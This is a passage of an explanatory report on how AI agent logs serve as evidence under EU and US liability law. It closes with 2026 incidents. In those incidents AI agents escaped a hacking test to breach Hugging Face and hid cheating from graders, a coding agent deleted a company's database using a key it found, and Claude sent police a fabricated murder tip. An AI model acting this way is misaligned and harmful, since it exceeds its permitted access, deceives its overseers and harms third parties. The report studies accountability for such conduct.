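Both retention duties cover only logs under a company's control. The bank may hold the tool calls while the company hosting the model holds the reasoning trace, and nobody has to hold both. Mahale proposes that every company involved record a shared identifier for each run and that the documentation state who holds which part.

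### The draft logging standard

Companies often comply with EU product rules by following a technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, regulators presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The standard intended for logging, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) put its draft *AI trustworthiness framework* out for comment in May 2026 and closed comments on 20 August. It plans to publish the final standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duties begin. The draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation and the European standard connects it to the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970 entered its final ballot on 28 August, according to *When the agent becomes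 a witness*, a tutorial from the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery.

The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the developer to check that the system worked like the version the developer released and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention injured people or their lawyers. After assessing the hazards, developers decide how much traceability their system needs.

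Some of the draft's provisions would still help claimants. If a possible harm is irreversible, the logs must last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. The draft also counts something that should have happened but didn't as an event, so an approval that never arrived could have its own log entry.

However, the draft defines harm as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. It counts damage to property only if that damage could lead to one of these. A company that lost 40,000 euros would probably not benefit from the longer retention period, even if its agent were high-risk.

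Mahale finds the drafting process circular. The Act leaves the contents of most logs to the standard, but the Commission's instructions for the standard contain only 32 words on logging, and these refer back to Article 12 of the Act. The committee has therefore had to write much of the detail itself, and can still change it before the standard is published.

### The new Product Liability Directive

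The AI Act gives regulators, but not victims, access to logs. A victim's best route may be the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text.

As under the UK's Consumer Protection Act, claimants don't have to prove carelessness. The directive also covers software, except free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. Only individuals can claim, and only for:

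- death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

An injured person can also recover financial losses that result from such damage, including lost wages. The directive doesn't cover financial loss on its own, so it wouldn't help the company or its client in the payment case, or a private person whose shopping agent paid a fraudster. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase has warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses.

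The rules on evidence are easier to see in a case that the directive does cover. Suppose a woman uses an agent to manage her father's prescriptions. The agent doubles a dose, and he spends a week in hospital. He sues the developer, which has the log.

Under Article 9, he first has to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The hospital's records and the original prescription would probably be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the developer to present it in a form that is easy to understand, which would matter if the log ran to thousands of pages. The developer can ask for evidence too, such as the daughter's messages to the agent.

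The father still has to prove his claim, but Article 10 helps him in several situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence that Article 9 requires | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury | The product was defective |
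| The product was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. If the log showed that the daughter had entered the wrong dose and confirmed it twice, the developer would have a good rebuttal.

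The first presumption works well if the developer has the log and refuses to produce it. It is less certain to work if no log exists, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A developer that never recorded tool calls could argue that it has disclosed everything it has.

The father would then have to rely on another presumption. The directive's preamble gives a product that lacks legally required logging as an example of one that breaks a safety rule, but this would help him only once a law requires the logging. If the prescription agent counted as a medical device, the AI Act's logging duty would not apply until August 2028. He could also argue that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult. The prescription and the pharmacy's records might show that a defect was likely, and the developer would then have to rebut the presumption without a log of its own.

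The directive mostly concerns manufacturers, importers and sellers. A care company that ran the agent and kept the log would not normally be a defendant under these rules, and the father would need to use national procedural law to get its records. He would also need to act quickly, because the company might delete the log after six months, even though he has three years to sue after he learns about the injury, the defect and who is responsible.

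### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, which could have included claims against deployers. It dealt mainly with evidence. National law would still have decided what counted as careless and which losses a victim could recover.

Courts could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to preserve and disclose evidence if the claimant had a plausible case and had already tried to obtain that evidence. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the duty of care in question.

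The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. The claimant would have had to show that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output led to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output. If the system was high-risk, the defendant could have avoided this presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. A company with a good log would therefore have had a reason to share it.

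The client in the payment case would have gained little from these rules, because the disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems. For other systems, the presumption of causation applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove, and that would be hard to argue when a log allows replay.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the European Parliament argued about bringing it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna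 Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, also considers the Act sufficient for autonomous agents.

The AI Act may prevent some harm, but it doesn't entitle victims to compensation, and its logging duties have not started. The case against new rules is stronger for physical injuries, because the Product Liability Directive already helps those claimants. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and it probably doesn't cover harm from an unreleased model that escapes during a test. The AI Act doesn't apply to testing before release either. Van Sparrentak's proposal would cover such escapes, but the Commission would have to propose the law because the Parliament can't.

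### Discovery in the United States

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Under the federal rules, a party must produce documents and electronic data in its "possession, custody, or control" if the effort is proportionate to the needs of the case. The client in the payment case could ask for the agent's log, the approval settings, records of near-misses and any emails about them, without relying on a special law about AI.

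Interpreting a log also requires some explanation of how it was designed. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery, which defends a position and then subjects it to hostile questioning, argues that claimants should ask for the log's specification, the history of the company's retention policy, and the settings that controlled which entries the software sampled or redacted. Without these, nobody can tell whether a missing entry means an event never happened or the software could not have recorded it.

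Suppose the payment software had logged only one run in 100 to save space. The chance that it recorded at least one of the three near-misses would be:

1 − 0.99³ = 3%

A log with no near-misses would then prove almost nothing. The essay concludes that anyone who relies on a missing entry should have to prove that the log would have recorded the event if it had happened, but acknowledges that no court is known to have held this. By the end of August 2026, no American court order had directly addressed whether an agent's log was authentic.

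### When a record is lost

Once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence. Companies usually do this with a "litigation hold", which suspends routine deletion. In the payment case, the duty would probably begin soon after somebody noticed that the client's money was missing. The company would also need to ask the model's host to keep the reasoning traces, which the host's software might delete after 30 days.

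Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records it should have preserved for litigation because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, a federal court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. For example, it might let both sides tell the jury about the missing log.

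A court can impose the most serious measures only with proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. It can then presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, or tell the jury that it may or must presume this (an adverse inference). It can also decide the whole case against that party.

| What happened to the log in the payment case | Probable result under Rule 37(e) |
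|---|---|
| The software never recorded one | None, because the rule covers only lost records |
| Routine deletion removed it before anyone expected a lawsuit | None |
| Routine deletion removed it after the client complained, but the host has a copy | None, because the company can replace it |
| The same, but there is no other copy | Measures to cure any harm to the client's case |
| A manager deleted it to stop the client from seeing it | An adverse inference, or judgment for the client |

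A company that carelessly loses its log is therefore much better off than one that destroys it deliberately, and a company that never kept a log may face no penalty under this rule. The EU's directive is stricter in one respect, because a developer that fails to disclose a log faces a presumption that its product was defective, even without proof that it meant to hide anything. The directive is similarly unclear about logs that never existed.

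A client could still argue that it was careless to let an agent make large payments without keeping a record. The client would need to show that the missing record contributed to the loss, perhaps because a log would have revealed the near-misses in time.

### Prompts and privilege

When a company investigates a loss, its questions to an AI system may become evidence. American law protects confidential communications with a lawyer to get or give legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and material that a party or its representative prepares for litigation (work product). Neither would normally protect the original decision log, because the agent produced it while paying invoices.

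ComplexDiscovery describes two rulings from February 2026 that reached opposite results. In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant used a consumer AI assistant to write about 31 documents outlining his defence, then shared them with his lawyers. The judge found that neither protection applied because the AI service was not his lawyer, its terms allowed it to disclose information to others, and his lawyers had not asked for the documents.

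A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, another court had protected a woman's AI queries as work product. That protection normally ends when the work is disclosed to an opponent, and the court reasoned that typing a question into an AI does not do this because the AI is a tool, not a person. The two cases differed in their facts as well as their reasoning, since the woman in *Warner* was preparing her own case without a lawyer.

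Other rulings draw finer distinctions about which AI-related material a party must hand over. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court gave a litigant's AI-assisted material some protection but held that the other side could learn which tool had produced it. In a December 2025 ruling in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, the court treated lawyers' investigative prompts as protected opinion work product, but held that the party had lost protection for an investigation it had made an issue in the lawsuit. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge ordered a party to produce its expert's prompts because using the AI was part of the expert's method. The district judge then put that order on hold.

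If the manager in the payment case asks the agent the next morning why it paid, a court that follows *Heppner* might order the company to hand over the conversation. The company would have a stronger claim to protection from disclosure if its lawyer directed the investigation, but that protection could weaken once an expert presents the results in court. The reasoning in the *Shell* order should worry an expert who ran 500 replays and reported only the 100 most favourable.

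### Whether it pays to keep a log

A deployer that can choose whether to keep a log has to consider what the log would cost it in court. Suppose an accident causes a loss of 1 million euros, and the deployer is at fault in 30 per cent of such accidents. If the log always reveals the truth, the deployer pays in full in those cases and nothing in the others:

0.30 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 euros on average

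Without a log, the result depends on who has to prove fault. On a claim for 1 million euros, the deployer pays 100,000 euros on average if the claimant has to prove fault and wins only 10 per cent of the time, but 900,000 if the court presumes fault and the claimant wins 90 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Average payment with a log | Average payment without a log | Effect of keeping the log |
|---|---|---|---|
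| The claimant has to prove fault | 300,000 | 100,000 | Costs 200,000 |
| The court presumes fault | 300,000 | 900,000 | Saves 600,000 |

The log and the deployer's conduct are the same in both rows, so the burden of proof alone decides whether logging pays. More generally, it pays when

w × L > f × L + C

Here w is the claimant's chance of winning without a log, L is the loss, f is the share of accidents in which the deployer is at fault, and C is the cost per accident of keeping the log. If C is 20,000 euros, logging pays when claimants win more than 32 per cent of cases without a log.

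A log also gives the deployer more reason to be careful. If better checks cut the share of accidents that are the deployer's fault from 30 to 10 per cent, a deployer with a log pays 200,000 euros less per accident on average. Without a log, if claimants' chances of winning don't depend on what happened, the average payment stays at 100,000 or 900,000 euros, so better checks save money only by preventing accidents.

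Even if courts presume fault when a log is missing, a company can still save money by deleting a log after an accident. Suppose it produces every log that clears it and destroys the rest without anyone finding out. It pays nothing in the 70 per cent of cases where the log clears it. In the other 30 per cent, what it pays depends on the claimant's chances of winning without a log. Averaged over all accidents, it pays 30,000 euros if the claimant has to prove fault and 270,000 if the court presumes it. Both are less than the 300,000 euros an honest company pays on average.

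An adverse inference may not be enough to prevent this, because the company then pays only what it would have paid if it had kept the log. Suppose the court detects half of all deletions and awards the full million in those cases. A company at fault pays the full million if it keeps its log. If it deletes the log, it expects to pay 550,000 euros when the claimant has the burden of proof and 950,000 when the court presumes fault. To remove the advantage of deleting, a court would have to add a penalty of at least 900,000 euros to each detected deletion under the first rule, but only 100,000 under the second. Better detection also reduces the advantage, and deletions are easier to detect if the company regularly gives the log's latest fingerprint to an outsider.

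The example simplifies the incentives. A log can also prevent accidents, satisfy an insurer or help a deployer recover money from the developer. A presumption of fault also makes some careful companies, including some that lost a log by mistake, pay for accidents that were not their fault. Still, the example shows why the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive matters for deployers. The Product Liability Directive's presumptions mainly affect developers and other suppliers, and American claimants usually have to prove negligence themselves. Unless a national law or contract says otherwise, many deployers are still closer to the situation in the first row of the table.

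### Reasons to keep less

Agents' logs contain information about people who never chose to deal with an agent. The payment agent's log might include suppliers' bank details, employees' names and an email from a supplier's bookkeeper explaining that an invoice is late because of an illness. Anyone who steals the log gets all of this.

EU data protection law generally allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a specified purpose. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. Mahale proposes keeping execution logs for ten years, the same period as the technical documentation, but acknowledges that this raises an unresolved question under data protection law. The possibility of a future lawsuit could justify keeping almost anything forever, so a company would need a more specific reason, such as the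 period in which customers can bring claims.

A court order to preserve evidence can affect people outside the lawsuit. In 2025, during copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. ComplexDiscovery notes that a narrower, negotiated arrangement later replaced the order.

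Trade secrets are a weaker reason for keeping no logs, because courts can limit who sees them. A log can reveal a developer's hidden instructions or a deployer's prices, and competitors could train their own models on detailed reasoning traces. But the European Union's new directive requires courts to consider trade secrets before ordering disclosure, and lets them keep those secrets confidential during and after the case. The AI Act also requires authorities to treat the logs they obtain as confidential. These protections make it easier to keep a sensitive log without making it public, although a small developer may still doubt that a large competitor's lawyers and experts will keep its secrets.

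A company can reduce the privacy problem by keeping different parts of a log for different periods. In the payment case, it could keep tool calls, settings and approvals for several years but delete the text of ordinary emails after six months. It would keep the full record of any run that ended in a near-miss, a complaint or a loss. This would delete the bookkeeper's remark about an illness but keep the forged invoice and the three near-misses. But if a fraud went unnoticed for a year and nothing had flagged the run, the company would have proof of the payment without the email that led to it.

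## What the records did in three incidents of 2026

When an AI agent causes harm, the public usually learns about it from a company that holds the log, long before a court orders anyone to disclose that log. In three incidents in 2026, companies published parts of their records, and others used them to argue about who was responsible.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents running those models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

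Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had traces of the intrusion on its own servers. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning traces, their tool calls and the messages they had left for one another. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about their other activity. Because of the attack, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files.

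OpenAI already had software that monitored reasoning traces, but had used it mainly on agents that write code for its staff, not on research tests like this one. Its researchers studied the relevant traces only after the break-in, when they analysed millions of runs. They found that models which tried to hide their cheating from automated graders had explicitly described these attempts in their reasoning.

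The researchers also found a likely reason for much of the behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators say that some tasks may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

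This helps explain the agents' conduct and is also evidence about OpenAI's. The company set the tasks, trained its research model to be highly persistent and, during training, unintentionally rewarded runs in which agents got around their restrictions.

### Warnings before the break-in

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 days from when OpenAI first saw the problem to when it shut down the last active copy of the models involved. Most of the paper's timeline comes from OpenAI's own disclosures.

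| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and there was forbidden internet access | They did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | An alert led them to agents that were probing the internal network and using the message board | They advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server | They took the server offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
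| 19 July | Another alert revealed unusual activity | They stopped the test and soon connected it to Hugging Face |

Employees therefore read some of the records in time. The responders on 27 June saw the message board, but OpenAI reports that in early July its existence was not apparent to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. A court that combines what different employees knew might still treat the company as having known about the board.

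OpenAI also published evidence that better precautions were available. It estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It tested the review software from its commercial coding product on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

A claimant would still have to show that somebody would have acted on the alert. Staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, which weakens that claim. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If that rule had been in place in July, the claimant could have argued causation much more easily.

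Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's mild assessment that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls OpenAI's failure to detect later attacks on the same software "nothing short of negligence", though this is a professional opinion, not a legal finding. Hindsight is a poor explanation for the decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after staff discovered that agents controlled a server, although it may well make the sighting in May look more alarming than it was.

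Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Negligence does not require any.

### "Rogue" agents and their critics

OpenAI's report attributes the incident to misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) in an "outlier scenario". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues object to calling the agents "misaligned", "autonomous" or "rogue". They argue that people set the agents' goals and limits, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". They would begin with management's decisions and treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also objected to talking about AI tools as if they were people.

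The critics are right that researchers will not learn from the agents' traces why the staff on call decided on 27 June to let the test continue. A report that spends most of its pages on the agents can also give readers the impression that the agents were the main decision-makers.

But research into a model's behaviour can also be used against its developer. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden infrastructure more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that it had rewarded some of this probing. A claimant could use both findings to argue that the company should have noticed the tendency before it gave the model hacking tasks. Tracing an agent's actions to human decisions doesn't settle who is to blame, because people can make reasonable decisions that turn out badly, but the warnings make OpenAI's decisions hard to defend.

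The limits of the outside review give the critics a stronger argument. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), they produced 91 pages to OpenAI's 37, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Those seven days include the break-in but none of the earlier warnings. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues add that the reviewers did not assess the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's investigation.

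The published record may also be incomplete. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues write that outside researchers or affected companies have since disclosed at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI, and cite an NBC News report about agents that hijacked a German website. In its own report, OpenAI says that agents in a separate research project used leaked credentials to write to Hugging Face's site on 26 May, but that it has no evidence this was connected to the July break-in. Hugging Face may have its own records of those visits, but only OpenAI can check what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another at the time.

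### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's main database and recent backups in nine seconds. The agent came from the software company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. About a day later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

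According to Crane, the agent was working on a test version of the software when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the data.

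Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test version and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this answer as a confession, with "the agent on the record, in writing".

The confession, like other explanations that agents give afterwards, is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, and Crane's post quotes no reasoning from before the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about the details because some of them come from the chatbot itself. The word "guessed" suggests a careless mistake. The agent's conduct would look much worse if it had known that the volume also held the live database. The original reasoning trace might help an investigator determine whether the agent guessed or knew.

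Anyone with access to the relevant files can check other parts of the confession. The agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", which are instructions to a program that tracks code changes. A request to Railway to delete a volume is not a git command, so the agent may have broken the spirit of this rule but not its wording. The confession omits this distinction, which a lawyer for any of the four companies would probably want to make.

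Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the model developer's role for a later article. Others also blamed PocketOS. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to giving an agent access to the live system. Brinsa notes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. The answers in the right-hand column below are arguments each company could make, whether or not it has.

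| Company | Main criticism | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user and deployer) | It left a powerful key where the agent could find it, and its only other backup was three months old | Railway did not warn it what the key could do |
| Cursor (tool maker) | It advertised protection against destructive actions | It also recommended human approval for sensitive operations |
| Anthropic (model developer) | Its model took a drastic step that nobody had requested | It did not control the key, the backups or the missing confirmation |
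| Railway (cloud host) | Its keys had unlimited powers, and it required no confirmation | Its documentation disclosed that deleting a volume deletes the backups |

The database would probably have survived if the key had been stored elsewhere or had narrower permissions, if Railway had asked a human for confirmation, or if the agent had consulted Crane first. Each company can therefore point to a but-for cause that another company controlled. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, strengthened the case against Railway by replying within minutes that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

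Crane's post could also help PocketOS's customers. Some of them had people arriving to collect cars the next morning and no record of the bookings. If they sued, PocketOS would struggle to deny that it had stored the key, and Railway's lawyers could add that Railway had documented the danger to the backups. The lasting damage may be modest, because Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but nobody seems to have announced a lawsuit or an official investigation.

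### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these pages was on a police site that asks the public for information.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." The model also claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, but the page did not contain a description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything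 destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

The police and Anthropic each had a record of the tip, but neither knew about it. The police had a copy in the website's files, where the system had marked it as spam and not forwarded it. Anthropic had a record in its test log. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the tip there on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

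Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other incidents and says that the cases Anthropic has identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". For the tip, that was partly luck, because it was stopped by the spam filter and not by any precaution Anthropic had taken. A detective who received it might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

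Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This may not explain the false tip, because the form worked and the instructions did not forbid the model to use it. A gap in the instructions seems to better explain why the model submitted the form, though not why it invented a sighting. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic accepts that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but says it also needs better training and automatic checks because ambiguous tasks come up every day in ordinary use.

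A person who knowingly invents evidence for the police may be committing a crime. Nobody at Anthropic knew about this tip, so any case against the company would more plausibly be about carelessness. A claimant could get the instructions and the date from the log, and would also want to know who decided to let the model use randomly chosen live websites and whether anyone was assigned to read the results.

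### How long the records went unread

Another log, at Anthropic, went even longer without anyone examining it properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The company had found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered in August when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR.

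| Incident | When the agent acted | When the log's holder discovered it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 24 April | Within about 10 minutes | The damage |
| Hugging Face | 11 July, when agents first ran commands on its servers | 20 July, 9 days later | An alert, and evidence from the victim |
| Philadelphia | 18 July | 28 September, 72 days later | A check of test logs |
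| Anthropic's fourth hacking case | January | August, about seven months later | A request from an outside reviewer |

In these four cases, people discovered the incidents fastest when the damage was obvious. Victims whose losses are harder to see cannot ask for a log if they do not know that an agent has harmed them.

Anthropic then widened its search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It reported on 9 September that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The false tip came to light 19 days later. Anthropic may not have included that transcript in the search, or may have regarded a false tip as less serious than a break-in. Either way, the search was designed to find one kind of harm, so it is weak evidence that the logs contain no other kind.

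The search also shows that a developer can review an enormous number of logs within weeks, which makes it harder for a company of this size to argue that regular reviews of tests on live websites would be impractical. In the PocketOS incident, however, the agent finished in nine seconds, so even a diligent log reviewer would have been too late. Only a limit on the key or a confirmation step could have helped.

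### Who tells the story first

The party with the agent's log usually gives the first detailed explanation. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did, but it could not say who was behind it or what the agents were trying to achieve. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes other companies' leaders pressing OpenAI for information in late July, when OpenAI had promised a report but given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement.

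Whoever holds the log can decide which parts to publish and how to describe them. OpenAI wrote about outlier behaviour, Anthropic about persistence, and Crane about the failures of two suppliers. Crane was the injured party, so developers are not the only ones with this advantage. All three drew attention to something other than their own decisions, although they also published facts that critics could use against them.

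A developer has a harder time leaving things out of its account of an incident when the victim also has records. Anthropic's report did not name the organisations affected, partly at their request, but Philadelphia's police identified themselves and confirmed the tip from their own files. Hugging Face could also check OpenAI's account of the intrusion against its own records. Neither victim's records could show what the developer's staff had discussed, or when they had first noticed a problem.

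### Investigations still open

Official investigators may be able to obtain those internal records. In early November 2026, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues listed inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by:

- a US Senate subcommittee;
- the FTC, which is also investigating Anthropic;
- a coalition of state attorneys general;
- the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.

None of these had reached a public conclusion by then. It was also unclear in July whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

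OpenAI's lawyers may resist some requests by claiming privilege. According to the company's report, outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were assisting its lawyers, so parts of the experts' analysis could be claimed as privileged. The claim probably wouldn't cover the original logs or messages that staff wrote before any lawyer was involved. Staff messages from 27 June, when employees decided not to stop the test, and from the days before testing resumed on 7 July could be more useful to investigators than anything the agents wrote.
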